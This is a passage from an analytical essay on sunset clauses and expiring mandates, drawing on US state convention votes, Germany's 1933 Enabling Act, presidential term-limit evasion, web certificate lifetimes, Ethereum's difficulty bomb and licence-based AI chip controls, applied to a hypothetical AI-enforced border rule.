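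That convention met after voters approved it in a special vote in September 1966, by 160,280 to 31,680. The yes side received about 40,000 fewer votes than in 1950. According to the Maryland State Archives, the Assembly had this time passed a law before the vote that set a date for the convention if voters favoured one. The US Supreme Court had also begun to require legislative districts of equal population, so legislators had less to protect by refusing to call a convention.

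When the question returned in 2010, 897,239 people voted yes, 751,228 voted no and 216,817 did not answer. The yes votes were 48 percent of the total, including blanks, and fell 35,404 short of a majority. The official summary of *Question 1* (2010), from the Maryland State Board of Elections, had stated the stricter rule before the vote, so careful readers knew that a blank would count against a convention. Snider objects that the legislature exploited vague wording to set a nearly impossible threshold, and relied on the courts to treat the dispute as a political question outside their authority.

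### Hawaii's blank ballots

Hawaii's highest court settled the counting rule after the vote. In November 1996, 163,869 people voted for a convention and 160,153 against. Another 45,245 left the question blank, and 90 marked both answers.

The state had previously ignored blank ballots on this question. A few days before the election, the elections office printed a fact sheet saying it would do so again, and it told the main group campaigning for a convention the same thing. The attorney general agreed after the vote. But the constitution requires "a majority of the ballots cast upon such a question", and the Hawaii State AFL-CIO, a federation of labour unions, sued, arguing that blank ballots count as ballots cast.

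The Hawaii Supreme Court accepted this argument in *Hawaii State AFL-CIO v. Yoshina* (1997). The constitution requires a majority of the "votes tallied" for amendments, and the drafters explained in their 1950 committee report that they chose those words to exclude blank and spoiled ballots. For calling a convention, they wrote "ballots cast" in the same section, so the court concluded that they meant to include the blanks. The yes votes were 44 percent of the 369,357 ballots, so the question failed.

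Supporters of the convention then sued in federal court, where a district judge found the vote fundamentally unfair and ordered a new one. A federal appeals court reversed that order in *Bennett v. Yoshina* (1998). The court found it unbelievable that thousands of people had left the question blank in reliance on the old rule and would have voted yes had they known the new one. It said Hawaii had gone from treating indifference as neutral to treating it as a reason not to hold a convention. A state may even require a majority of everyone entitled to vote to call a convention.

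That reasoning is more convincing about voters than about the campaign. The group that had asked about blanks claimed it changed its strategy because of the answer. If it had known the rule, it could have focused on people likely to skip the question, but it would have needed another 20,810 yes votes, equal to 46 percent of the blanks, which would have been difficult. A slim majority of those who answered had voted yes in 1996, but when the question returned to the ballot in 1998, about 63 percent of those who answered voted no.

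Hawaii's rule in effect counts a blank ballot as a vote against a convention. It treats voters as giving what Madison called tacit assent to the existing constitution, even if they left the question blank because they had no opinion.

### Who counts and who acts

Michigan shows how much a counting rule can matter. Many voters used to skip the convention question, and a majority of those who answered it was not enough to call a convention. According to CBS News' *Michigan voters to decide on state constitutional convention. Here's what that means* (2026), a 1960 voter initiative changed the rule to count only people who answered the question. Voters approved a convention at the next vote, in April 1961, and it wrote the constitution that Michigan still has.

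Officials can also prevent a vote by keeping the question off the ballot. Oklahoma's constitution required a vote in 1990, but the legislature refused to hold one. In 1994 the legislature asked voters to remove the requirement, and they declined. Oklahoma has not voted on calling a convention since 1970.

An AI-enforced mandate with a regular public vote could fail in any of these ways. Suppose the country with the closed border votes as Maryland did in 2010, with 48 percent for opening it, 40 percent for keeping it closed and 12 percent not answering. Neither side has a majority of everyone who voted, so if the rules require one, whether the border opens depends on which outcome is the default. The drafters have to choose the counting rule and the default outcome together, before anyone knows which side the rule will help.

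The drafters also have to decide who carries out the result. If the assembly must pass a law before the AI systems stop enforcing the closure, members who gain from the closure can block the result, as Maryland's legislators did in 1951. The drafters could instead follow the example of 1966 and instruct the systems in advance to stop once the vote goes against the rule. The assembly could then no longer obstruct the result, but whoever certified it could, and the systems would still need a reliable way to recognise a majority.

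### Why voters keep refusing

Thirty-six refusals could mean that people are content with their constitutions. The margins and the range of states, from Alaska to Connecticut, support this. Voters can also change a constitution one amendment at a time, so they may see no need for a convention.

Nikolas Bowie, a law professor at Harvard, attributes the refusals to call conventions to fear of majorities. His *Who's Afraid of a Constitutional Convention?* (2026) describes how a coalition led by the American Civil Liberties Union and labour unions opposed Rhode Island's 2024 ballot question on calling one. The coalition warned that a convention "is controlled by the majority" and would put abortion access and LGBTQ+ rights at risk, in a state where Democrats outnumber Republicans three to one. The same worry makes some people want to exempt a ban on torture from any renewal vote. Bowie thinks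 people who fear even a majority on their own side have given up on democracy. That seems too harsh, since a minority can reasonably fear a majority it usually votes with.

Snider puts more weight on organised interests. He argues that legislatures want to control which amendments reach the ballot, and that groups good at lobbying legislators would lose some of that advantage at a convention. Newsday's *Constitutional convention voted down* reported that unions, environmental groups, Planned Parenthood and officials of both major parties urged a no vote in New York in 2017. In Alaska in 2022, opponents outspent supporters by almost 80 to 1, by Snider's count. He infers motives from incentives and distrusts the groups' own explanations, so it is hard to use those explanations to test his theory.

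Alaska's earlier votes on a convention had attracted little attention, according to the Associated Press's *Alaska voters reject constitutional convention*, but in 2022 one opposition group alone raised more than $4.5 million. The no vote was 72 percent in 2002, 67 percent in 2012 and 70 percent in 2022, so money can't explain most of the opposition. It may still have kept support from growing in a year when many Alaskans were angry with their legislature. The results also don't show that voters were content.

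The journal article *Conventional Wisdom?* observes that few researchers have studied what voters think about automatic convention questions. In Michigan, a poll taken a month before the 2026 vote and reported in CBS News' *Michigan voters oppose constitutional convention by nearly 2 to 1* found 51 percent against a convention and 26 percent in favour, with nearly a quarter undecided. If the early count holds, most of the undecided who answered the question must have voted no. That looks more like caution than devotion to the 1963 constitution. The political scientist John Dinan, quoted by Ballotpedia, notes that an automatic question may reach the ballot with little public discussion because no legislator has had to argue for it.

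Voters must also compare a constitution they know with whatever unknown delegates might propose. When Michigan voters rejected a convention, they approved new limits on campaign contributions in the same election, with 82 percent in favour in an early count. They were willing to change the law when they could read the change first. If the citizens of the border country could vote only on whether to reopen their whole charter, they might refuse every 20 years even if most of them wanted the border open.

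## Time limits removed by the rulers they bound

Maryland's legislators ignored a convention vote they disliked, but they could not choose who voted, as the German government did in 1933. The Enabling Act let that government make laws for four years without the national parliament, the Reichstag, after which it would need a new Reichstag vote to keep the power. Within four months, the government had removed its opponents from the Reichstag.

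### An act with two time limits

The Reichstag passed the Enabling Act on 23 March 1933, less than two months after Adolf Hitler became chancellor, and it took effect the next day. The act let the cabinet make laws on its own, including laws that departed from the constitution. Only the 94 Social Democrats present voted against it. The government had shut out all 81 Communist members, and the other Social Democrats were in prison or in exile.

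Article 5 of the Enabling Act contained two time limits. The act "becomes invalid on April 1, 1937" and also "if the present Reich Cabinet is replaced by another" (*The Enabling Act*, 1933, translation from German History in Documents and Images).

A limit of this kind had worked in Germany ten years before Hitler's government adopted a version of it. *Ermächtigungsgesetze von 1914 bis 1933 und die SPD*, a 2014 paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), lists eleven earlier enabling acts, most of which dealt with war, inflation or some other emergency. An act of October 1923 was to lapse if the government or the parties in it changed. The Social Democrats left the coalition three weeks later, the act lapsed, and the next chancellor had to ask the Reichstag for a new one that December.

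The research service quotes a legal scholar, Christian Bickenbach, who thinks the 1937 date was meant to make the act look like its predecessors. The jurist Hans Schneider (1953), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, explains the date by the four-year length of the Reichstag's term. Both may be right. The act also protected the Reichstag, the Reichsrat (the chamber that represented the states) and the rights of the president. Schneider calls these protections political concessions, which the government made because it needed a two-thirds majority. Members of the middle parties voted yes, hoping that the limits would restrain Hitler.

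### Who was "the present government"?

In March 1933 the Nazis held a minority of the cabinet posts. Alfred Hugenberg, leader of their coalition partner, the German National People's Party, was minister of economics and agriculture. He left the government on 29 June 1933, and two new ministers replaced him. His departure would have given opponents a strong case that the Enabling Act had lapsed if it had used the wording of October 1923, but under the 1933 wording the general view was that nothing relevant had changed.

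The historian Rudolf Morsey's *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933* (2010) reprints what jurists wrote at the time about whether a change of government would end the act early. Carl Schmitt held that the present government was essentially determined by its leader. Georg Kaisenberg thought that only the chancellor's resignation would count as a replacement. Heinrich Krüger agreed, and repeated a colleague's remark that asking what would end the act early belittled a great event.

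Their reading had some support. Germans named governments after their chancellors, and the drafters of October 1923 had mentioned the parties when they wanted a change of coalition to count. But a 1931 tariff law had named the chancellor when its drafters wanted only his resignation to count. The 1933 text mentioned neither the parties nor the chancellor. No one was assigned to decide whether the government had been replaced, so the decision fell to the cabinet, which would lose its powers if it found that a new government had taken over.

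Schneider concludes that the regime never took any of the act's limits seriously and that legal writers helped to play them down. He thinks the writers did this because events had carried them along and they were looking for a legal order that would fit what had already happened, not because they conspired.

### A Reichstag without opponents

The cabinet used its new powers to remove opposition parties from the Reichstag, which would have to renew those powers. A law of 31 March 1933 cancelled the Communists' seats. On 7 July the interior minister cancelled the Social Democrats' seats, and the small State Party lost its seats too. On 14 July another cabinet law made the Nazi party the only legal party.

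The act forbade cabinet laws that affected the Reichstag as an institution. The jurist Ulrich Scheuner argued in 1933 that the cabinet could still change how Germans elected the Reichstag and even take away its right to legislate. On that view, the act protected little more than the Reichstag's existence.

The first deadline, 1 April 1937, remained, but the regime soon made it matter less. On 30 January 1934, more than three years before that date, the Reichstag passed a law on the "reconstruction of the Reich", which allowed the cabinet to make new constitutional law. This power was wider than the one due to expire, and it had no expiry date. The cabinet abolished the Reichsrat two weeks later, and in August 1934 it merged the presidency with Hitler's office.

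### The renewals of 1937 and 1939

Morsey's documents show officials arguing in January 1937 over whether the deadline still mattered. Franz Medicus of the interior ministry thought no renewal was necessary. He wrote that a cabinet that could make constitutional law could surely make ordinary law, and that Hitler was the supreme lawgiver anyway. He found that expiry would leave only one gap, the lack of a rule for when new laws took effect.

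Friedrich Kritzinger of the justice ministry agreed that the cabinet needed no new authority. He also thought that having the Reichstag grant it would imply that the Reichstag stood above Hitler, which did not match the real distribution of power. Officials then drafted a permanent law on legislation to replace the act. In one version, the Reichstag merely asked Hitler to issue the law himself.

Hans Lammers, who ran Hitler's chancellery, believed the law required something new by 1 April. Hitler at first wanted the Reichstag to pass the permanent law. But at a cabinet meeting on 26 January he chose to extend the old act instead, for psychological reasons and especially because of opinion abroad. The Reichstag extended it unanimously four days later.

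The second renewal came two years early. On 30 January 1939 Lammers sent Hitler a note giving the act's expiry date. Hitler asked for an extension to 10 May 1943, officials drafted it, and the Reichstag passed it, all that day. Germany had annexed Austria the year before, and Hitler wanted the enlarged Reichstag to confirm his powers. The interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, told the members that the act would now last until the end of their term, when the next Reichstag could make laws itself.

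| Date of decision | Who decided | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March 1933 | Reichstag, with 94 votes against | 1 April 1937 |
| 30 January 1937 | Reichstag, unanimously | 1 April 1941 |
| 30 January 1939 | Reichstag | 10 May 1943 |
| 10 May 1943 | Hitler, by decree | None |

Nobody in the German Reichstag could safely have opposed the renewals of 1937 and 1939. German History in Documents and Images' *Adolf Hitler at the Lectern in the Kroll Opera House* describes a Reichstag made up entirely of National Socialists, which mainly served to make the regime look legitimate. Yet anyone who judged the clause by its procedure would have found nothing wrong, because each renewal came from the proper body, well before the deadline and for a fixed term. On paper, these renewals look more orderly than those of Section 702, which a working Congress often extended at the last minute.

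### Extension by decree

By October 1942 the war had ruled out an election, so no new Reichstag would take over lawmaking. Frick proposed extending both the Reichstag's term and the act by one year. A chancellery official preferred a longer period, at least for the act. He noted that the public would treat any extension of the Reichstag's term as a clue to how long the war would last.

Hitler chose to extend both the Enabling Act and the Reichstag's term by four years, and planned a Reichstag session for 30 January 1943. On 21 January he signed the Enabling Act's extension as a Reichstag law, although the Reichstag had not yet voted on it. Three days later he cancelled the session. The cabinet extended the Reichstag's term until 1947 by its own law, but Frick had already advised that the cabinet could not properly extend the Enabling Act that way.

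In March an official named Ficker set out the remaining options. The Reichstag could still meet, even shortly after the deadline, and extend the act retroactively. Hitler could extend it by decree. The cabinet could give itself a new legal basis under the law of 1934. Or the act could expire, since the public took cabinet laws with Hitler's signature for granted and only a few lawyers would remember where the power had come from.

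On 10 May 1943, the day the Enabling Act expired, Hitler issued a decree noting that the act was "formally" expiring and directing the cabinet to go on using the powers it granted. He reserved the right to have the Reichstag confirm them later, but the Reichstag never passed another law. Schneider compares the manoeuvre to that of Baron Münchhausen, the fictional baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

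The decree is dated 10 May in Morsey's text and at the signature in Schneider's reprint, though the reprint's heading has 1 May. It sets no end date and leaves confirmation open. German History in Documents and Images summarises it as making the act permanent, which is inaccurate, though the effect was the same for as long as the regime lasted. The act ended only when the Allies repealed it after Germany's defeat.

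By then the cabinet had made 986 laws under the act, according to the yearly counts that Morsey reprints. The Reichstag had passed seven in the same period, two of which extended the act.

In 1944 the jurist Gerhard Wacke wrote that the second time limit, which concerned a change of government, could now raise only a smile. He thought it unthinkable that Germany should have returned in May 1943 to the constitutional principles of ten years earlier. Expiry in 1933 would have returned lawmaking to an elected parliament. By 1943 the regime had destroyed that system without anyone amending the default outcome, so expiry would have changed nothing.

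The regime still took care over the expiry dates, and Schneider's account of the officials and judges suggests a reason. He cites Arnold Brecht, a former senior civil servant, who believed that the officials and judges would probably have defended the republic against an open coup. Once the president had appointed Hitler and the Reichstag had passed the act, they saw no choice but to obey. The regime needed these people, so it had a reason to observe legal formalities, although this never led it to give up a power.

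### How often presidents outstay their terms

The Enabling Act is a single, extreme case. Presidential term limits offer more cases. A term limit is stricter than a sunset clause because it doesn't allow the president to renew the power. When the last term ends, somebody else takes office by default.

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) surveys attempts to evade term limits since 2000, covering 234 incumbents in 106 countries. Three of the researchers reported in The Atlantic, as quoted in Democracy Chronicles' *How Authoritarians Subvert Constitutional Constraints*, that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term made a serious attempt to stay, and two-thirds of those succeeded. About two in nine presidents therefore outstayed a limit that had come due.

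Presidents have mostly done this by legal means, and five methods are common.

| Method | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | Rwanda's Paul Kagame, by referendum in 2015 | He won further terms in 2017 and 2024 |
| Adopt a new constitution and count terms afresh | Peru's Alberto Fujimori, who ran for a third term in 2000 | He won, then fell within months |
| Have a court reinterpret the limit | Bolivia's Evo Morales, in 2017 | He ran in 2019 and resigned after a disputed count and protests |
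| Install a stand-in successor | Russia's Vladimir Putin, in 2008 | He served as prime minister and returned as president in 2012 |
| Postpone the election | Joseph Kabila of the Democratic Republic of Congo, in 2016 | He stayed two more years, then left |

Morales had first tried to amend the constitution. Voters narrowly rejected the amendment in a 2016 referendum, but the constitutional court then ruled that he could run anyway. A drafter who blocks one method may therefore only lead a president to try another. Hitler's government also combined several methods. Its jurists reinterpreted the second time limit, the law of 1934 worked like a new constitution, and the renewals took the form of ordinary amendments.

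The figure of one-third depends on what counts as a serious attempt. *The Twice and Future President* (Mulholland 2025) discusses "Trump 2028" merchandise from the Trump Organization and remarks by President Trump that suggested he was open to a third term. These may test public opinion, but they don't change any rules. Counting them as attempts would raise the number of attempts and lower the rate of success.

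### What stopped the ones who failed

Versteeg and colleagues found that courts mostly validated presidents' attempts to overstay their term limits, and they suggest that broad resistance movements might work better. Much of the earlier literature, by contrast, had looked to judges to enforce the limits.

Burkina Faso is the clearest example of such resistance. In October 2014 its parliament was about to vote on an amendment that would have let Blaise Compaoré, president for 27 years, run again. Crowds stormed the building and set it on fire, and he resigned the next day. Legislators can also refuse, as Nigeria's Senate did in 2006 when it threw out an amendment that would have allowed Olusegun Obasanjo a third term. He left office the following year.

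Some courts have enforced the limits. Colombia's constitutional court had accepted the amendment that allowed Álvaro Uribe a second term, but in 2010 it blocked a referendum on a third, and he stepped down. In February 2024 Senegal's Constitutional Council annulled President Macky Sall's postponement of an election due that month. The vote took place in March, and an opposition candidate won. In both countries the president obeyed the judges, and officials were ready to carry out the ruling.

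These exceptions suggest some caution about the general finding. A president who has already filled the court with allies is more likely to ask it for a ruling, so the cases that reach judges may be the ones in which they are least independent. A president who expects a firm court to stop him may never try, so the count of failed attempts misses cases where the court enforced the limit by deterring him. The two-thirds success rate has the same problem, since it covers only presidents who thought an attempt worth making, and those who gave up the idea would probably have done worse.

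The effect of protest is hard to measure for a similar reason. Crowds may gather because a president already looks weak, and soldiers who decline to fire on them may have turned against him beforehand. The cases do show that presidents who failed to extend their time in office lacked cooperation they needed. Compaoré needed deputies who could meet and vote, Obasanjo needed senators' support, and Sall needed officials willing to ignore a court.

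### El Salvador in 2025

El Salvador's constitution barred presidents from serving consecutive terms. In 2021 President Nayib Bukele's party won control of the Legislative Assembly. On its first day, the new Assembly dismissed the judges of the constitutional chamber. Their replacements ruled a few months later that Bukele could seek a second term, and he won it in February 2024.

One assembly still had to approve a constitutional amendment and the next had to ratify it, so voters could elect a new assembly in between. In January 2025 the assembly completed a change that let a single assembly amend the constitution by a three-quarters vote. On 31 July 2025 it voted 57 to 3 to let presidents, including Bukele, stand for re-election without limit and to lengthen their terms from five years to six. The amendment also moved the next presidential election from 2029 to 2027.

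As in Germany, the decisive step came well before the vote that removed the limit, when the president's allies gained control of the assembly and chose the judges. They then removed the other barriers one at a time, each in legal form. The delay between two assemblies was the only barrier that gave ordinary voters a say, and the assembly removed it by following the delayed procedure one last time.

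*Legalistic autocrats* (2025) uses a new dataset on amendment rules to examine whether leaders respect term limits in countries that became democracies in the wave that began in the 1970s. It compares constitutions under which the chambers of parliament vote jointly with those under which they vote separately. The rule may matter because a president with a large majority in one chamber can sometimes outvote a hostile second chamber in a joint sitting, but not when each chamber has to agree. El Salvador has only one chamber, so its voters did not have the protection of a second chamber's vote.

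### Whom the figures cover

The 234 incumbents all governed when elections and written constitutions were the normal source of legitimacy. Colombia had competitive politics, while Putin and Kagame faced little effective opposition, so an average across such different countries predicts poorly for any one of them. The survey doesn't cover monarchs or rulers who never had a limit to evade. It also doesn't show how many presidents would have left without a limit, so we cannot credit the limit with every on-time departure.

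All of these presidents also governed through people. Each method in the table requires some of them to cooperate, whether legislators, judges, election officials or a successor who keeps his side of the bargain. Each failure happened because enough of them refused, or because crowds made it too difficult to go on. We therefore cannot use the data to estimate how often a regime would try to outstay its mandate if AI systems did the work of the officials and soldiers, or how often it would succeed. Fewer people could refuse, which suggests that attempts would succeed more often, but we cannot estimate how much more often from these cases. How well each method works might also depend on who could change the systems' instructions.

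## Machine permissions that lapse unless renewed

In May 1943 Hitler could extend an expiring power by decree because officials and judges went on obeying him. Some machines already enforce expiry dates without any official. When a website's security certificate expires, web browsers warn visitors away, and the website's owner cannot extend the certificate by decree.

### Why browser makers stopped relying on revocation

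A security certificate is a file that ties a web address to a cryptographic key, so that a browser can check that it has reached the real site. Organisations called certificate authorities issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the address, and each certificate has an end date. If the owner sells the address or a thief copies the key before that date, the seller or thief could impersonate the site for as long as the certificate remains valid.

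Issuers can revoke a bad certificate, which cancels it before its end date. Industry rules require them to do this within 24 hours in certain circumstances. Revocation works only if the issuer learns of the problem and publishes the cancellation, and the browser then checks for it and gets an answer in time. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) describes failures at each step. Issuers do not always revoke on time, even when they know exactly which certificates are bad. A page that loads content from many addresses may need dozens of queries to outside servers, and browsers sometimes give up on them. An end date avoids these steps because the browser only compares the date in the file with its own clock, a check the ballot calls "incredibly reliable".

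The forum is a voluntary body of certificate issuers and browser makers. In April 2025 its members voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47, in three steps. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla voted in favour, as did 25 issuers. Five issuers abstained and nobody voted against. The averages below assume that the trouble starts at a random point in a certificate's life and that nobody revokes the certificate.

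| Date of issue | Longest life | Average time a bad certificate stays valid |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 24 days |

The first step took effect on schedule, according to *47-Day TLS Certificates*, a guide updated in November 2026, so the limit is now 200 days. The forum can still change the later steps. Each step applies only to new certificates, much like a savings clause, so a certificate issued on 14 March 2026 could remain valid until mid-April 2027.

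Authority that somebody has to withdraw, such as that of an AGI project with kill switches, continues when a mistake, delay or lost message holds up the withdrawal, whereas authority that ends unless renewed would stop. A border rule with an end date would also stop applying, if the machines at the border checked the date.

The effect of an expiry date depends on who checks it. Websites and issuers would often prefer longer-lived certificates, but browsers check the date, and they don't control the browsers. According to *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty-Seven Days* (Ristić, 2025), issuers refused to accept shorter lifetimes in 2020, and Apple imposed the 398-day limit anyway. The issuers had to comply because so many people used Apple's browser. The limit has held because a powerful outside party enforces it. If the border country's regime also supplied the machines that check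 the end date, it would be like an issuer that owned every browser.

A website whose certificate lasts 47 days must renew it about eight times a year. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Lifespan reduction for TLS certificates* recommends automating renewal to prevent lapses through human error. This is sensible for certificates because each renewal tests whether the applicant still controls the address, which a program can check. Renewal of a closed-border rule should depend instead on whether people still want the border closed. A program that renewed the rule every 47 days would meet the deadline without anyone deciding whether to keep it.

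### Certificates for AI systems

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a signed certificate that would permit a particular AI system to do a particular job in a particular country. An assessor would score the system on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability, and refuse the certificate if any score fell below a threshold. The certificate would carry an expiry date and a revocation status. A hospital or a port could check it before letting the system work, much as a browser checks a website's certificate.

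The check could also come before every act. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture that registers each AI agent to a responsible person or organisation and checks its actions against the law in force at that moment. If the border country's assembly repealed the permit rule, the systems would stop refusing applicants the same day. But a law that nobody repeals is still in force, so constant checking would not help citizens whose assembly was deadlocked. Whoever kept the register of valid laws would also have great power over the systems, and the paper lists the governance of its registry as an open question.

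### Ethereum's difficulty bomb

Ethereum is a network of computers that keep a shared record of transactions, with no company in charge. When it started in July 2015, it used proof of work, in which machines called miners competed to solve a numerical puzzle for the right to add the next block of transactions and earn a reward. The developers planned to replace this with proof of stake, in which people who deposit the network's currency add the blocks instead. The miners' owners stood to lose their income from mining, so they had a reason to resist.

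The developers therefore built a timer into the software, which became known as the difficulty bomb. Tual (2015), in *Ethereum Protocol Update 1*, announced that the puzzle would grow exponentially harder, though nobody would notice for about a year. The network would then remain useful for three or four months before it reached an "Ice Age" in which the puzzle was too hard for anyone to solve. The timer was meant to guarantee a change of software within 16 months, or by about December 2016.

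Ethereum's difficulty bomb added a little extra difficulty to every block. Haynes, Klopfenstein and Nag, who studied how to predict its effects, explain that this extra amount doubled every 100,000 blocks, or about every 15 days at normal speed. After ten doublings, or about five months, it was 1,024 times larger. The software also adjusted the difficulty continually to keep blocks about 13 seconds apart, and its smallest adjustment was 1/2,048 of the current difficulty. The network absorbed the extra amount while it was much smaller than that adjustment. Blocks began to slow noticeably when it reached about a tenth of the adjustment, and each further doubling made the delay worse.

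Proof of stake was not ready in 2016, and the developers postponed the timer six times. The dates below come from the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol History*.

| Upgrade | Date | Blocks of delay added | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantium | 16 October 2017 | 3.0 million | 3.0 million |
| Constantinople | 28 February 2019 | 2.0 million | 5.0 million |
| Muir Glacier | 2 January 2020 | 4.0 million | 9.0 million |
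| London | 5 August 2021 | 0.7 million | 9.7 million |
| Arrow Glacier | 9 December 2021 | 1.0 million | 10.7 million |
| Gray Glacier | 30 June 2022 | 0.7 million | 11.4 million |

Each postponement kept the doubling formula but changed its input. The new software subtracted the total delay from the true block number, so the timer ran as if the network were younger than it was. A regime could extend a mandate the same way. The text would still end the border rule after twenty years, but the systems would count those years from a date later than the real start.

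Nixo's *Timeline of all Ethereum forks (2014 to present)* explains that a change to Ethereum's rules takes effect only when the people who run the network's computers install software that contains it. If they disagree, the network can split in two, as it did permanently after a dispute in 2016. A few miners could not extend the old system for everyone, but most of the network could agree to postpone the deadline. The deadline therefore worked much like a reauthorization clause, since it forced participants to make a decision but left them free to choose more time.

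At first the developers tried to keep miners from profiting from the delays. Byzantium also cut the reward to 3 ether per block, so that miners would earn about as much as if the timer had gone on slowing the network (Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *EIP-649*). Later the developers set the date to fit their own schedule. Beiko, Hancock and Rush (2021), in *EIP-4345*, aimed for a switch to proof of stake before June 2022 and added that, if it was not ready, "the bomb can be delayed further". It was not, and by June blocks were arriving every 16 seconds. In the discussion *Delaying Difficulty Bomb to mid August 2022*, a participant reported that the developers had settled on mid-September by rough consensus because they thought they could make the switch by then.

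This time they did, and Ethereum moved to proof of stake on 15 September 2022, about a day after the block at which the developers had predicted that the slowdown would return. The switch came nearly six years later than the 2015 announcement had promised. The timer's effect on the developers' pace is unknown, but it did ensure that the old system could not continue just because nobody had changed it. Miners who wanted to keep that system would have had to remove the timer from the software themselves and persuade others to join them.

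This pressure hurt users, who had no part in the delay. In the forum thread *EIP-5133*, one participant complained that slower blocks had raised fees and reduced activity, and asked the developers to postpone quickly if the switch was delayed again. The same problem would arise if a border country's hospitals ran under the expiring mandate. A missed deadline would hurt the patients more than it would hurt the regime.

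### Chips that need a fresh licence

Researchers have proposed limiting how long the chips that train and run AI systems can work without a new licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, calls this offline licensing. An authority signs a licence, a short coded message, and the chip checks the signature. The chip can then run for a set time or number of calculations before it needs another licence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the chip does not need an internet connection, because the licence can be delivered on a physical drive.

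MacAskill's computation clock lacks a meter that does not depend on the regime's own accounts, and a limit on calculations would supply part of one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a finding that Nvidia's H100 chips already count their calculations and that engineers could add a maximum set by a licence. It still rates on-chip metering as the most technically ambitious monitoring proposal.

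Designs differ in what stops when a licence expires. The chip might shut down or run at reduced capacity (*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025)). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a licence might be required only for very large training runs, or for all uses of the chip except a basic set of safe actions. That exception could keep a court's records or a hospital's machines running while the border systems stopped, which would answer part of Madison's objection to general expiry.

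The issuer might be a regulator, the other party to a treaty or a group of governments. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers letting any one government in a group sign, or requiring a majority or all of them. Suppose five neighbouring governments held the keys to the border country's chips. If one signature were enough, the regime would need the support of only one of them to keep the chips running. If all five had to sign, any one government could switch off the country's computers, or threaten to do so to get a favour. A majority rule avoids both extremes, though three governments could still agree to demand something in return for their signatures.

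These governments would be keyholders in a fuller sense than the AGI project's founders, as long as they did not share in the regime's power. But a regime that signed its own licences would be no more limited than the German cabinet of 1943. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes whoever holds the signing key as the governing authority, and treats custody of the key as a basic assumption of the scheme.

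Time is the main practical obstacle. Petrie estimated in 2024 that existing chips with certain common security features could support a basic version within a year through a change to their firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. Stronger protection would have to be built into the chip, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warns that new chips take years to design and manufacture, and even longer to displace old ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that chips without any such mechanism will keep working through a long transition. These older chips matter less for controlling the largest training runs, which need huge numbers of new chips, than for ending a mandate like the border rule, because a system that reads permit applications might run on old chips. The locks are also unlikely to be perfect. Even *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which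 favours firmware controls, presents them as a way to reduce smuggling, not as complete security.

Lawmakers have so far focused on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have reached forbidden destinations. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*). The methods under discussion include inspections, statements by companies and signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).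 Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

The US Chip Security Act would not create renewable licences. *The Chip Security Act*, CAIS Action Fund's defence of the bill, quotes a clause saying that the act may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch". The fund describes this as a prohibition, but the quoted words only rule out a requirement. The clause would presumably also cover a licence that disabled a chip at expiry. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to put the bill into the annual defence package with few changes, but Congress had not yet passed the package. The clause suggests that legislators will accept a chip that reports its location well before they accept one that stops working without outside approval.

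### Events in place of dates

A permission can also end when something changes. Makers of aircraft software use other software to test their work, and regulators accept a testing tool's results only if the maker has shown that the tool is reliable, which is called qualifying the tool. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes the conditions in the aviation standard DO-330 under which a tool loses its qualification.

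The maker may keep using the tool as long as the tool, its requirements and its environment stay the same. If only the environment changes, for example because the tool moves to a different computer system, the qualification ends unless the maker shows that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, the maker must qualify it again, at least for the parts that the change affects. Whether a change ends the qualification depends on whether it affects what the tool's results prove, not on the size of the change.

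Zietsman argues that the written instructions that govern AI systems should work similarly. They should name the events that end their validity, a date by which somebody must recheck them even if none of those events occurs, and the person responsible. He offers aviation only as an analogy, and he promotes his own framework for writing such documents, so his claim that no existing AI rule requires this deserves some caution. The idea suits the border rule well. If the ruler closed the border because of an epidemic, the rule could end when the epidemic did. It could also end whenever engineers replaced the AI systems that interpret it, because nobody would yet have checked that the new systems interpreted it as the old ones had.

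Somebody must decide that the event has happened, and the Enabling Act in effect left that decision to the cabinet it limited. The aviation standard avoids this by putting the burden of proof on the party that wants to continue. The maker has to persuade a regulator that nothing relevant has changed, and the permission lapses if the maker does nothing. Ethereum solved the problem differently. Its switch to proof of stake began when the total difficulty of all past blocks passed a set number, and every computer on the network could calculate that total from the shared record. Few political events are as easy to measure. The end of an epidemic is harder to establish, and a regime that kept the health statistics could report the epidemic as ongoing for decades.

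### Lapses that nobody intended

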